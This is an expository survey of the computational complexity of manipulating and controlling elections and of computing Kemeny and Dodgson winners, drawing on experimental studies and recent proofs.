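Complexity theorists usually treat a probability as non-negligible if it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of the input size. A computer can then repeat a random trial until it succeeds, and the total time grows only polynomially. Voters can try many ballots on a computer, but they can't draw a new electorate if nobody can manipulate the current one.

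For a neutral rule with four candidates and a million voters, Isaksson and colleagues guarantee that at least about one profile in 10⁴⁰ is manipulable, even if ε is as large as possible. The more general bound of Mossel and Rácz gives about one in 10⁵⁴¹. In small elections, the bounds can be weaker than the theorem they refine, which guarantees at least one manipulable profile. With ten voters and four candidates, there are about 6 × 10¹³ profiles, and the share that Isaksson and colleagues guarantee is about 10⁻²⁵, which is far less than one profile.

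The true shares are probably much larger. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. Under plurality, the share of profiles that a single voter can manipulate is of order 1/√*n*, so roughly one in a thousand for a million voters, up to a constant factor. Better proofs could not remove this decline, because a single voter can manipulate plurality only when the leading candidates are within a vote of each other, which is rare in large elections. The much higher rates that Durand measured are for coalitions of any size.

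Impartial culture also makes close results unusually common. If each ballot is instead drawn independently from a distribution in which one candidate is the most likely to be ranked first, the chance that a single voter can manipulate plurality falls exponentially as the electorate grows, so no polynomial lower bound can hold. Friedgut and colleagues note that no such theorem could cover every distribution, because for any rule one can choose a distribution that produces only profiles no voter can manipulate.

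### Distributions designed to be hard

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, tried to avoid depending on a convenient distribution. They wanted to test algorithms on a distribution that concentrates on hard elections, in the hope that an algorithm that usually succeeds there would usually succeed elsewhere too. They called it a junta distribution, because a few powerful instances represent all the others. For manipulation by a coalition, it has to meet five conditions:

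- The problem remains NP-hard when restricted to elections that the distribution can produce.
- The answers "yes" and "no" both keep at least some fixed positive probability, so an algorithm can't succeed by always giving the same answer.
- Every election that can occur has a probability of at least 2^(−*p*(*n*)), where *p* is some polynomial and *n* is the size of the input.
- All rivals of the coalition's favourite are equally likely to take any given place on an outsider's ballot.
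- The coalition fails if all its members cast the same ballot.

For weighted coalitions, a greedy method provably usually succeeds on one such distribution under rules such as Borda and veto with a fixed number of candidates. In the case of veto with three candidates, each of the *n* manipulators has a random weight between 0 and 1. Each rival starts ahead of the coalition's favourite by a random amount between 0 and *W*, the manipulators' total weight. The manipulators then vote in turn, each vetoing whichever rival is currently stronger.

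The method can miss a successful manipulation only if the two leads add up to between *W* − 1 and *W*, so that the coalition has at most one heavy voter's weight to spare. For any given value of one lead, an error requires the other to fall within an interval of length 1 in a range of length *W*. The probability of an error is therefore at most 1/*W*, or about 2% for 100 manipulators with a total weight of 50.

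This theorem covers one reasonable distribution. Procaccia and Rosenschein hoped, but did not prove, that success on a junta distribution carries over to others. In support, they showed that the greedy method also usually works on uniformly random scores, unless the coalition's size is close to the square root of the number of voters outside it.

*Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) shows how little the first three conditions guarantee. Its example uses SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. For each input length *n*, the example assigns almost half the probability to one obviously satisfiable formula, almost half to one obviously unsatisfiable formula, and 2^(−*n*²) to each other input of that length.

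This distribution meets all three conditions because every formula can occur, the two answers are about equally likely, and no probability is too small. Yet an algorithm that recognises the two special formulas and answers "yes" to everything else is wrong with probability below 2^(−(*n*² − *n*)). The same trick works even for the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

Erdélyi and colleagues stress that this doesn't refute the voting result. Procaccia and Rosenschein intended researchers to add other conditions to the three core ones for each application. In the distribution they used for voting, all elections of the same size that can occur also have similar probabilities, a stricter condition that the SAT example fails. But Erdélyi and colleagues doubt that any simple set of conditions can identify distributions that are hard for every relevant problem. If they are right,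 an algorithm's success on a junta distribution is little evidence that it will succeed on other distributions, which need their own tests.

### How rarely a fast method can fail

NP-hardness puts some limit on how often shortcuts can succeed. In *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012) consider fast algorithms that use no randomness and may give wrong answers. They count the errors among all inputs of length *n*. If inputs are strings of zeros and ones, there are 2^*n* inputs of that length. The table shows what would follow if such an algorithm existed for even one NP-hard problem.

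| Errors at length *n* | Consequence |
|---|---|
| At most a fixed power of *n* | P equals NP |
| Quasi-polynomial, such as *n*^(log *n*) | Every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm |
| Eventually at most 2^(*n*^*c*) for every *c* > 0 | The polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes built on NP, collapses to a low level |
| At most 2^(*n*^(1/*k*)) for one fixed *k* | Nothing surprising, since some NP-hard problems have such algorithms |

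Most researchers consider the first three consequences very unlikely. For IRV, this means that if P doesn't equal NP, no fast deterministic algorithm for deciding whether one voter can elect a given candidate can limit its errors to polynomially many at each input length.

That still allows extremely high success rates. There are about 10³⁰¹ inputs of length 1,000. An algorithm that is wrong on one in a trillion of them makes about 10²⁸⁹ errors, while *n*³ errors would be only a billion. The theorems rule out only algorithms that are very close to perfect, and a manipulator would be satisfied with a far less accurate one.

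The last row of the table relies on padding, which attaches a long string of ones to each instance of any NP-hard problem, so that an instance of length *l* grows to slightly more than *l*^*k*. The problem is still NP-hard, but almost every string of the new length lacks the required ending, so its answer is "no". An algorithm that always answers "no" is then wrong on at most 2^(*n*^(1/*k*)) inputs of length *n*. With *k* = 2 and *n* = 10,000, that is at most 2¹⁰⁰ errors out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs. NP-hardness alone therefore doesn't guarantee that even a tiny fixed share of instances is hard.

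Padding also shows that these counts depend heavily on how the input is written. The counts also give every input equal weight, whether or not it resembles a real election. Hemaspaandra and Williams describe how misleading equal weighting can be for SAT. Modern SAT programs need exponential time on random formulas of a standard kind, yet engineers have used them to help check parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. The two researchers suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that practical formulas are easier because they describe systems with many repeated parts. Real ballots have structure too, so even a rule that was hard to manipulate on most random profiles might be easy to manipulate in real elections.

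## Changing the result by adding or removing candidates and voters

Even when every voter is sincere, someone may be able to get the result they prefer by altering the structure of the election, such as who stands or who votes. This is called *electoral control*. The standard methods, according to *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026), are adding, deleting or partitioning either candidates or voters. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of control in 1992 and assumed, as they had for manipulation, that the attacker knows every ballot.

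Some forms of control are illegal and others are ordinary campaigning. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) mentions recruiting a candidate to split a rival's support, urging an independent to withdraw, driving elderly supporters to the polls, and spreading rumours that police will arrest voters with outstanding warrants.

### A spoiler in the 209-voter election

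Suppose only L and B are on the ballot in the 209-voter election about number formats. B wins by 105 to 104. If L's backers get U added to the ballot, the plurality count becomes 104 for L, 98 for B and 7 for U, and L wins. U is a spoiler because it has no chance of winning but takes seven votes from B.

This is constructive control, because L's backers want to elect a particular candidate rather than only stop one from winning, which would be destructive control. B's backers could respond by persuading U to withdraw, or by keeping seven L supporters at home, which would cut L to 97 votes.

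With one possible spoiler, the organiser can check the result with and without that candidate. With 20, there are about a million combinations, and the votes each spoiler takes depend on who else is standing. Choosing the right combination under plurality is NP-hard. Adding or deleting voters under plurality is easy, since the organiser only has to recruit supporters of their preferred candidate or remove supporters of rivals who are ahead.

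### What "resistant" means

Researchers call a rule immune to a type of control if that control never works. If it sometimes works, the rule is vulnerable when a fast algorithm can tell whether it works in a given election, and resistant when answering that question is NP-hard. Under these definitions, plurality counts as resistant to spoilers, even though it is the rule best known for them.

Only immunity guarantees that no attack exists. Under approval voting, for example, removing other candidates can never make the winner lose, as long as voters keep approving of the same candidates.

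Fallback voting is resistant to 20 of the 22 standard types of control. The exceptions are adding voters and deleting voters to stop someone from winning. *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* ranks fallback and one version of range voting highest among all known rules for resistance and immunity. In fallback voting, voters rank only the candidates they approve of. If more than half of the voters rank the same candidate first, that candidate wins. Otherwise the count adds second places, then third places, and so on until someone has a majority. If several candidates reach a majority at the same stage, the one with the most votes wins. If nobody ever reaches a majority, the candidate with the most approvals wins. Bucklin's rule is the special case where everyone ranks all the candidates.

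### Experiments with a ten-minute limit

In *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, Rothe and Schend (2012) ran the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. They used impartial culture and a model with two "mainstreams", in which each voter has a 1/3 chance of casting one common ballot, a 1/3 chance of casting another, and otherwise votes differently. The numbers of candidates and voters each ranged from 4 to 128, doubling at each step, which gave 36 election sizes. They generated 500 elections of each size for every combination of attack, rule and model, or 1.8 million in total.

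Their program first checked for simple reasons why an attack must fail. It then tried one set of candidates or voters after another, starting with the most promising, and stopped after ten minutes. The table shows results under impartial culture. Each cell gives the lowest and highest share of successful attacks among the 36 sizes, with the overall share of timeouts in brackets.

| Attack | Fallback | Bucklin | Plurality |
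|---|---|---|---|
| Add candidates to elect someone | 1–11% (51%) | 0–23% (50%) | 0–20% (50%) |
| Add candidates to stop someone | 53–92% (11%) | 71–99% (6%) | 70–99% (7%) |
| Delete candidates to elect someone | 13–33% (37%) | 13–58% (34%) | 5–66% (37%) |
| Delete voters to elect someone | 2–97% (16%) | 2–100% (11%) | not tested, known to be easy |
| Partition voters to stop someone | 37–100% (6%) | 60–100% (3%) | 55–100% (4%) |

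In the last row, the organiser splits the voters into two groups, each group chooses its winner or winners, and all the voters then decide between them. This is a simple model of gerrymandering. The attack is NP-hard under fallback and plurality, while its difficulty under Bucklin was still unknown. The hardness proof for fallback is among the most complicated in the area, yet the program nearly always found an answer. Rothe and Schend suggest that random votes are unlikely to produce elections as intricately structured as those in such proofs.

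The results are very different for attacks that use spoilers to elect someone. Under fallback voting with impartial culture, the program found a successful attack in 3.7% of elections, proved that none existed in 45% and ran out of time in 51%. With four or eight candidates, it always finished, and only 5% of those elections were open to attack. With 32 or more candidates, it ran out of time in more than 97% of elections.

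Rothe and Schend suspect that most of the unsolved elections have no successful attack, because when the program found an attack, it usually did so quickly. That is plausible but unproven. The timeouts are weak evidence that the problem is hard in practice, since a better method than trying sets in turn might have solved many of these elections.

They conclude that control is often feasible in practice despite NP-hardness. Their results support this for preventing a candidate from winning and for deleting voters, but much less for using spoiler candidates to get someone elected. The success rates for deleting voters also depend on a generous limit, which let the organiser remove up to a third of the electorate. Impartial culture also makes elections unusually close, and the highest success rate for deleting voters under Bucklin fell from 100% in that model to 42% in the two-mainstreams model.

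### Exact answers on real ballots

Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2018), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, used integer programming, a more powerful method, on elections from PrefLib. An integer program describes a problem through whole-number variables, linear constraints and a total to maximise. When the organiser can delete voters under a points-based rule, the variable *x*ⱼ is 1 if voter *j* stays and 0 if the organiser removes that voter. The program maximises the sum of the *x*ⱼ, so that as few voters as possible are removed, while requiring the organiser's favourite to finish at least one point ahead of every rival.

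Integer programming is itself NP-hard, but commercial solvers are good at avoiding unnecessary work. They first allow fractional values, such as keeping 0.4 of a voter, because that version is quick to solve and gives a limit on how good any whole-number solution can be. They then fix variables one at a time and abandon any branch whose limit is worse than the best solution so far.

The researchers used the solver CPLEX on a desktop computer and always took the first candidate on PrefLib's list as the favourite. The Borda-like rule in the table allows tied rankings, so the elections for that rule come from a different part of PrefLib.

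| Attack | Elections where it is possible | Longest time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda-like rule, delete voters | 293 of 331 | 3.5 s | 25 s |
| Condorcet winner, delete voters | 605 of 627 | 0.08 s | 5.5 s |
| Maximin, delete voters | 605 of 627 | 28 s | 2 min |
| Bucklin, delete voters | 605 of 627 | 93 s | 7 min |
| Plurality, delete candidates | 627 of 627 | 5 min | 7 min |
| Bucklin, delete candidates | 627 of 627 | 8.5 h | 28 h |

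In every election, the solver found the smallest attack or proved that none existed. But the success rates are almost meaningless as a measure of danger, because the program didn't limit deletions. An organiser who can delete every rival can always make the favourite win, which is why the last two rows show 627 out of 627. Deleting voters works whenever at least one voter ranks the favourite first, since the organiser can remove everyone else. Polyakovskiy and colleagues published the running times but not the number of deletions, so their results don't show how many elections a small attack could change.

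The solver's running times can also mislead. Of the 627 elections, 523 have fewer than ten candidates, so an organiser could test every set of candidates to delete without a solver. CPLEX took over five minutes on the slowest plurality election, which had 10 candidates and 5,000 voters. Only 512 sets of those candidates include the favourite, and a simple program could count the votes for all of them much faster.

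The larger elections are more informative about deleting candidates. With at least 200 candidates, CPLEX took at most about 2 seconds under plurality, but between 2 and 8.5 hours under Bucklin. Most of these elections had only about five voters, which may have made the problem easier, though a small electorate doesn't guarantee that. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) notes that deleting candidates under Copeland's rule is NP-hard with just six voters.

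### An easy attack that usually doesn't exist

In a parliament, the person in charge may be able to set the order of votes. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studies this for two common procedures. The amendment procedure, which the British and American legislatures use, pits the first two proposals against each other, then the winner against the third, and so on. The successive procedure, common in continental Europe, takes one proposal at a time and accepts it if a majority prefers it to all the proposals still to come.

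The order of voting can matter under the successive procedure even when there is a Condorcet winner. In the 209-voter election, B is the Condorcet winner, but only 98 voters rank B first. If B comes up first, it drops out for lack of a majority, and L then beats U by 202 to 7. If L comes up first, it drops out with 104 votes, and B wins. Under the amendment procedure, B wins in any order.

Finding a suitable order, or proving that none exists, is computationally easy for both procedures. For the successive procedure with *n* voters and *m* proposals, the running time grows at most in proportion to *nm*². NP-hardness therefore doesn't protect either procedure from manipulation of the order.

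Bredereck and colleagues then measured how often such an order exists, using the 135 PrefLib profiles with complete rankings and an odd number of voters. They calculated the share of proposals, other than the original winner, that could win in some order.

| Procedure | Up to 4 proposals | 5 or more proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| Amendment | 0.0% | 3.5% |

The zero for the amendment procedure is another sign that majority cycles are rare. Under this procedure, changing the order of the proposals can change the winner only if there is a cycle at the top, and none of the 108 profiles with three or four proposals had one.

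The study also measured how many extra voters, all cooperating with the attacker, would be needed to change the winner in all 314 profiles with complete rankings. With up to eight proposals, the smallest group that could do this averaged 22% of the electorate under the amendment procedure and 26% under the successive one. With nine or more, it was about 39% under both. These groups are also easy to calculate, but few organisers could recruit that many people.

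### Why a left-to-right order makes control easy

Real preferences are more orderly than those in hardness proofs. Faliszewski and colleagues studied elections in which preferences are single-peaked along a line of candidates and the organiser knows the candidates' order on that line. For plurality, all six problems about adding or deleting candidates that are NP-hard in general have fast algorithms in this setting. The two NP-hard problems about adding or deleting voters in approval voting also have fast algorithms if each voter approves of an unbroken stretch of the line.

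Plurality becomes easy because a candidate's score depends only on the nearest remaining candidate on each side. If a voter's favourite is to the left of *c*, the voter prefers every candidate between that favourite and *c* to *c*, including *c*'s nearest neighbour on the left. That neighbour alone denies *c* the vote, whoever else is standing.

An organiser who wants to delete candidates can therefore work along the line. Choosing the two candidates who will remain next to the favourite fixes the favourite's score. The organiser then moves outward and records, for each pair of candidates who could end up next to each other, the fewest deletions needed for every rival already considered to score less than the favourite. With 20 candidates there are only 190 such pairs, compared with about half a million sets of candidates that include the favourite.

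Approval voting has a careful greedy method. Suppose the candidates stand in the order *x*, *p*, *y* and have 4, 3 and 4 approvals, and the organiser wants *p* to win. Four more people could register:

- one who approves only of *p*
- two who approve of *x* and *p*
- one who approves of *p* and *y*

To get ahead of *y*, *p* needs two voters who don't approve of *y*. The method first adds the voter who approves only of *p*, because that vote doesn't help *x* either, and then adds one who approves of both *x* and *p*. Now *p* and *x* have 5 approvals each and *y* has 4. To get *p* ahead of *x*, the method adds the voter who approves of *p* and *y*, and *p* wins with 6 approvals to 5 each for the others. With more candidates, the method deals with the dangerous rivals on one side of *p* from nearest to furthest, preferring voters whose approvals extend least far on the other side.

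Some problems remain hard when voters' preferences are single-peaked. Walsh showed that manipulating instant-runoff voting with weighted votes is still NP-hard in this case, even with three candidates.

### A few voters who don't fit the line

*The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) calls voters who don't fit the line "mavericks", perhaps because they care more about a candidate's religion than about taxes.

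Control by adding or deleting voters in approval elections stays easy if the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The organiser can try every way of including or excluding the mavericks and use the greedy method for everyone else. Ten mavericks give 1,024 combinations. When adding voters, only mavericks among the potential recruits count towards this limit, because the organiser can't change the ballots of registered voters.

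Under plurality, changing the result by adding or deleting candidates stays easy with any fixed number of mavericks. It also stays easy if every voter's ranking is a fixed number of swaps between neighbouring candidates away from fitting the line, since each candidate's score still depends only on a few nearby rivals. But it becomes NP-hard again if the number of mavericks can grow like any fixed root of the input's length, or if every voter may put one candidate first regardless of the line.

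A single maverick can be enough to make weighted manipulation hard. Under the veto rule with three candidates on a line, voters who fit the line never veto the middle candidate, so that candidate always wins or ties for first, and a coalition backing the middle candidate has nothing to compute. But if a maverick with weight 8 vetoes the middle candidate, a coalition with weights 3, 5, 1 and 7 has to give each of the other two candidates vetoes weighing at least 8, which is the same number-partitioning problem as before. With four candidates, one maverick can't cause this problem, because at least one of the two middle candidates still has no vetoes. The three-candidate case also needs a maverick with a very large weight, which is possible at a shareholder meeting but not where everyone has one vote.

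These algorithms assume that the organiser knows the line. In *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012) proved that measuring how far a profile is from single-peaked is NP-hard for many definitions of distance when the line is unknown, but easy for all the definitions they studied when it is known. The assumption is reasonable for well-known parties but less so for hundreds of search results.

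The number of mavericks is a bigger obstacle to using this theory to explain real elections. If 1% of 10,000 potential recruits are mavericks, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of them to try. Surveys suggest that the true share is often far higher, since one dimension rarely captures voters' ratings of parties. CPLEX solved the PrefLib elections without placing the candidates on a line, and most of those elections were small enough to be easy anyway. The theorems on single-peakedness prove that orderly preferences can remove NP-hardness, but so far they cover electorates much more orderly than most real ones.

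## Winners that are hard to compute: Kemeny, Dodgson and Stable Voting

Under some voting rules, finding the winner is NP-hard even when all the votes are honest. NP-hardness would be welcome if it stopped manipulators or dishonest organisers, but here it hinders the voters and officials who want a result.

### The Kemeny ranking

The best-known example is the rule John Kemeny proposed in 1959, which ranks all the candidates. A ranking and a ballot disagree on a pair of candidates if they put the two in opposite orders. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements across all pairs and all ballots. A group that needs only a winner can take the candidate at the top.

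Suppose three voters rank four candidates:

- voter 1: *a*, then *b*, then *c*, then *d*
- voter 2: *d*, then *a*, then *b*, then *c*
- voter 3: *b*, then *c*, then *d*, then *a*

The ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* matches voter 1's ballot. It disagrees with voter 2 on the three pairs that include *d*, and with voter 3 on the three pairs that include *a*, so its score is 6. Each of the other 23 rankings scores at least 7.

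Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that one can also find this ranking from the majorities alone. Here *b* beats *c* by 3 to 0. The other five contests end 2 to 1, with *a* beating *b* and *c*, *b* and *c* beating *d*, and *d* beating *a*. When a ranking follows the majority on a pair, it disagrees only with the minority. Overruling the majority adds the margin of victory to the ranking's score, because it then disagrees with the larger group. So every ranking's score is the total size of the minorities, here 5, plus the margins of the majorities it overrules.

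If we draw each majority as an arc from winner to loser, the task is to remove every cycle by reversing arcs with the smallest possible total margin. In this example, the arc from *d* to *a* is part of every cycle and has a margin of 1. Reversing it gives the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, with a score of 6. This ranking puts *a* first and *d* last, although two of the three voters prefer *d* to *a*.

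The Kemeny rule also has a statistical justification. If the votes come from the Mallows model, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely central ranking, because it has the fewest disagreements with the votes.

People also use the Kemeny rule outside elections, for example to merge search results or genetic data. Bredereck (2009), in *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, applies it to Formula 1, which at the time gave points only to the first eight finishers. Under that system, a driver who is always the last to finish still gets a point in a race where eight of the 16 cars drop out. That driver ends the season ahead of a rival who dropped out of that race and came ninth in all the others. The Kemeny rule would count every race in which the rival finished ahead.

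### Twenty-five years to settle three voters

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, but their proof needed many voters. In 2001, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard even with four voters, or any larger even number, and asked whether it is also hard with three.

Hardness is more difficult to prove for an odd number of voters because they can't tie, so every two candidates have an arc between them. With an even number, a proof can use ties to leave pairs of candidates unconnected, which makes it easy to copy a hard network problem into the majorities. Nobody proved the arc-reversal problem NP-hard for networks with every pair connected until the mid-2000s, and in 2019 Bachmeier and colleagues reduced the number of voters needed for hardness to seven. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes no margin,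 so their result also covered every larger odd number and left three and five open.

Peters settled both cases in July 2026 with a proof that AI models found. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, working alone, found a proof for five voters in about 6 hours and 45 minutes. Later, starting from a simplified version and notes by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it found one for three voters in about four hours. Peters simplified the result with help from both models and checked it with Claude models in the proof checker Lean. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three up. With two voters it is trivial, because either ballot is a Kemeny ranking.

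The proof starts from MAX CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point becomes six blocks of candidates. The majorities among the blocks form cycles, so that exactly two orders of the blocks minimize disagreement with the voters, one representing the left group and the other the right. Each link becomes two more candidates. One adds less disagreement if at least one end of the link is in the left group, and the other adds less if at least one end is in the right group. Only a link between the groups gives both reductions, so the ranking with the least disagreement gives the best division.

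The blocks must be very large so that no improvement elsewhere can justify breaking them up. With the block size in Peters's proof, a network of ten points becomes an election with three voters and about 880 million candidates. Smaller blocks would probably work, since Peters chose a generous round number, but the hard elections in this proof are still very different from real ones.

Even checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is hard in the worst case, so a losing candidate who doubts the result may have no quick way to verify it.

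### How agreement breaks the problem into pieces

An early improvement on trying every ranking was to find the best order for each set of candidates, building up from small sets to large ones. This works because the best order of a set puts one member last and the others in their own best order. Thirty candidates form about 1.1 billion sets, compared with 2.7 × 10³² rankings. Bredereck combined a method for small numbers of candidates with other shortcuts and solved real examples from sport and web search with up to 30 candidates.

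Larger problems require ways to avoid most of the search. *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation* (Davenport and Kalagnanam, 2004) was an early attempt. *Improved Bounds for Computing Kemeny Rankings* (Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam, 2006) developed better lower bounds on the score, some from majority cycles and some from linear programs. If several cycles share no arcs, any ranking must overrule at least one majority in each. In the four-candidate example, a single cycle is enough to show that no score can be below 6, which proves the ranking optimal without checking the other 23 rankings.

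The problem also splits into smaller ones when voters agree enough. Suppose the candidates form two groups, and everyone in the first group beats everyone in the second head-to-head. Then every Kemeny ranking puts the whole first group on top. If it didn't, a member of the second group would stand directly above a member of the first somewhere in the ranking. Swapping those two would lower the score without changing the order of any other pair. One can therefore rank each group separately. If 12 candidates split into three groups of four, there are 3 × 24 = 72 orders to check instead of about 479 million.

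Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier published a rule in 2014 that uses large majorities to find some of these splits. Suppose that, for every other candidate, at least three quarters of the voters agree on whether that candidate is better or worse than *a*. For any *b* that such a majority considers better and any *c* that such a majority considers worse, at most a quarter of the voters disagree with each comparison, so at least half rank *b* above *a* and *a* above *c*. In that case, some Kemeny ranking puts all the better candidates first, then *a*, then all the worse ones.

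*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) also settles the order of individual pairs. In the four-candidate example, suppose a ranking puts *c* above *b*. Moving *b* to just above *c* removes 3 disagreements with the voters, because *b* beats *c* by 3. The move can add disagreements only if *b* passes a candidate who beats *b*. Only *a* does, by 1, so the move always reduces the total by at least 2. Every Kemeny ranking must therefore have *b* above *c*. Each settled pair limits which candidates can stand between others, which often settles more pairs.

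The method was tested on Mallows votes with 500 candidates and ten voters. The table shows averages over 100 profiles for each φ. A block is a group of candidates that the method has to solve together.

| φ | Pairs settled | Largest block, from majorities alone | Largest block, after settling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 27 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 58 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 99.5% | 206 | 39 |
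| 0.90 | 98.7% | 484 | 155 |
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 500 | 498 |

At φ = 0.75, a voter puts two neighbours from the central ranking in the right order only 57% of the time, yet the problem still splits into small blocks. At φ = 0.95, where that figure is 51%, the method settles 95% of the pairs, but almost all the candidates end up in one block.

### Exact rankings for real profiles

An integer program can solve the remaining blocks. For each pair of candidates, it has a variable that is 1 or 0 depending on who ranks higher, and its constraints prevent any three candidates from forming a cycle. With 100 candidates, there are 4,950 pairs and 323,400 such constraints. Phung and Hamel report that the running time of a commercial solver given only this program quickly becomes unreasonable and unstable from about 100 candidates.

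Phung and Hamel ran their method, with its preparation, on all the PrefLib profiles with complete rankings and no ties, using a laptop and limiting the solver to 300 seconds. Only four profiles exceeded the limit. Ebadian and colleagues counted 7,742 profiles of this type, with up to 1,080 candidates. The slowest group that Phung and Hamel report, 569 profiles with more than 320 candidates each, took about 3.5 seconds per profile on average, including the preparation.

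Small blocks can't fully explain this, because the largest block in that group still averaged 225 candidates. Integer programs for this problem also seem to be easier than their size suggests, since the solver routinely finished without branching, even when it ran without the settled pairs. But without those pairs it often hit the time limit on the largest profiles, so two decades of better algorithms account for much of Kemeny's ease in practice.

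Most of the large PrefLib profiles have fewer than 20 voters, which is typical of sports results or music charts but not of public elections. Public elections are usually far easier to compute because they have few candidates. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate always comes first in the Kemeny ranking. Even a three-way cycle can be resolved quickly, by overruling the smallest majority. In the 2022 Oakland school board race, that was Manigo's 46-vote lead over Hutchinson, so the Kemeny rule would have ranked Hutchinson first, Resnick second and Manigo third.

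When exact methods are too slow, one can settle for a good ranking that may not be the best one. In a paper subtitled *What works when?*, Ali and Meilă (2012) compared many methods. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) offers fast methods with guarantees, including for cases where experts have already fixed the order of some pairs. It also cites a guarantee that ordering the candidates by their number of head-to-head wins never gives more than four times the minimum score.

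That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A ranking and its exact reverse together disagree with each ballot exactly once on every pair, so their scores always have the same sum. In the four-candidate example, that sum is 18 and the minimum score is 6, so the worst possible ranking scores 12. The guarantee allows scores up to four times the minimum, which is 24. It rules out any ranking only if the best ranking agrees with more than 80% of all the comparisons on the ballots.

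Fast methods usually do much better than such guarantees. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2025), in *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs*, studied a related NP-hard problem where the final ranking may contain ties. They used integer programming to check the best solutions that earlier heuristics had found on benchmarks from PrefLib and film ratings, and most were optimal.

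### Noise doesn't explain Kemeny's ease

Two papers by Xia and Zheng suggest that smoothed analysis, which explained why the simplex method is fast, does not explain the gap between theory and practice for Kemeny's rule. *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020) proved that finding a Kemeny ranking stays hard under noise. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2022) extended this result to the easier task of deciding whether any ranking achieves a given score.

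One of Xia and Zheng's models departs slightly from impartial culture. An adversary chooses a ranking for each voter, who casts it with probability 1 − α and otherwise casts one drawn uniformly at random. An algorithm may give up with probability at most 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of candidates, but any answer it gives must be correct. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can meet these conditions for Kemeny, even at α = 1 − 1/*m*, when only about one ballot in *m* follows the adversary. The proof assumes, as most researchers believe, that NP differs from ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly on average without ever making a mistake.

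Almost pure noise doesn't help, because it averages out. With 30 candidates and a million voters, the adversary controls about 33,000 ballots, while chance typically moves a head-to-head margin by only about 1,000. The adversary can therefore build a hard network into the expected margins, and with enough voters the actual margins will closely match it.

The proof needs an enormous number of voters, however. At α = 1 − 1/*m*, that number grows like *m*¹⁵, which is about 10²² for 30 candidates. So the theorem doesn't show that real elections with noisy votes are hard. Noise has more influence in smaller electorates, but it also reduces the agreement among voters that lets the problem be split into pieces. Xia and Zheng conjecture that Kemeny remains hard on average even under impartial culture.

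Independent noise is therefore a poor explanation for why Kemeny winners are easy to compute in practice. The theory of fixed-parameter algorithms fits the experiments better. The running time of such an algorithm may grow very quickly with one chosen quantity, such as the average number of disagreements between two ballots, but it grows only polynomially with everything else. If real ballots are similar to one another, that quantity is small. The 2020 paper also includes a positive parameterised result for typical profiles under noise.

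### Certified answers for Dodgson's rule

Noise does help with Dodgson's rule, named after Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring candidates on voters' ballots that would make that candidate the Condorcet winner, and the lowest score wins. A Condorcet winner has a score of 0, so finding the Dodgson winner is difficult only when there is no Condorcet winner. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that computing the score is NP-hard.

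Christopher Homan and Lane Hemaspaandra analysed a simple method in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners*. To find the Dodgson score of a candidate *a*, the method computes how many more votes *a* needs to beat each rival *b* whom *a* doesn't already beat. It then checks whether at least that many ballots have *b* directly above *a*. Swapping the two on any of those ballots gains *a* one vote against *b*. At most one candidate is directly above *a* on each ballot, so the swaps for different rivals are on different ballots. If every rival passes the check, the score is the total number of votes needed, and the method labels its answer "definitely". Otherwise the label is "maybe".

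In the four-candidate example, *a* loses only to *d* and needs one more vote against it. Two ballots have *d* directly above *a*, so *a*'s score is definitely 1. The same reasoning gives *b* a score of 1. But *c* needs one vote against *a* and two against *b*, and no ballot has *a* directly above *c*, so the answer for *c* is "maybe". One swap can gain only one vote against one rival, so *c* needs at least three swaps and *d* needs at least two. *a* and *b* therefore tie for first.

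The method works well when there are many more voters than candidates. Under impartial culture, with *m* candidates and *n* voters, a given rival stands directly above *a* on about *n*/*m* ballots, while *a* typically trails by only about √*n* votes. Homan and Hemaspaandra proved that the chance of getting a "maybe" for any candidate is below

2(*m*² − *m*)e^(−*n*/(8*m*²)).

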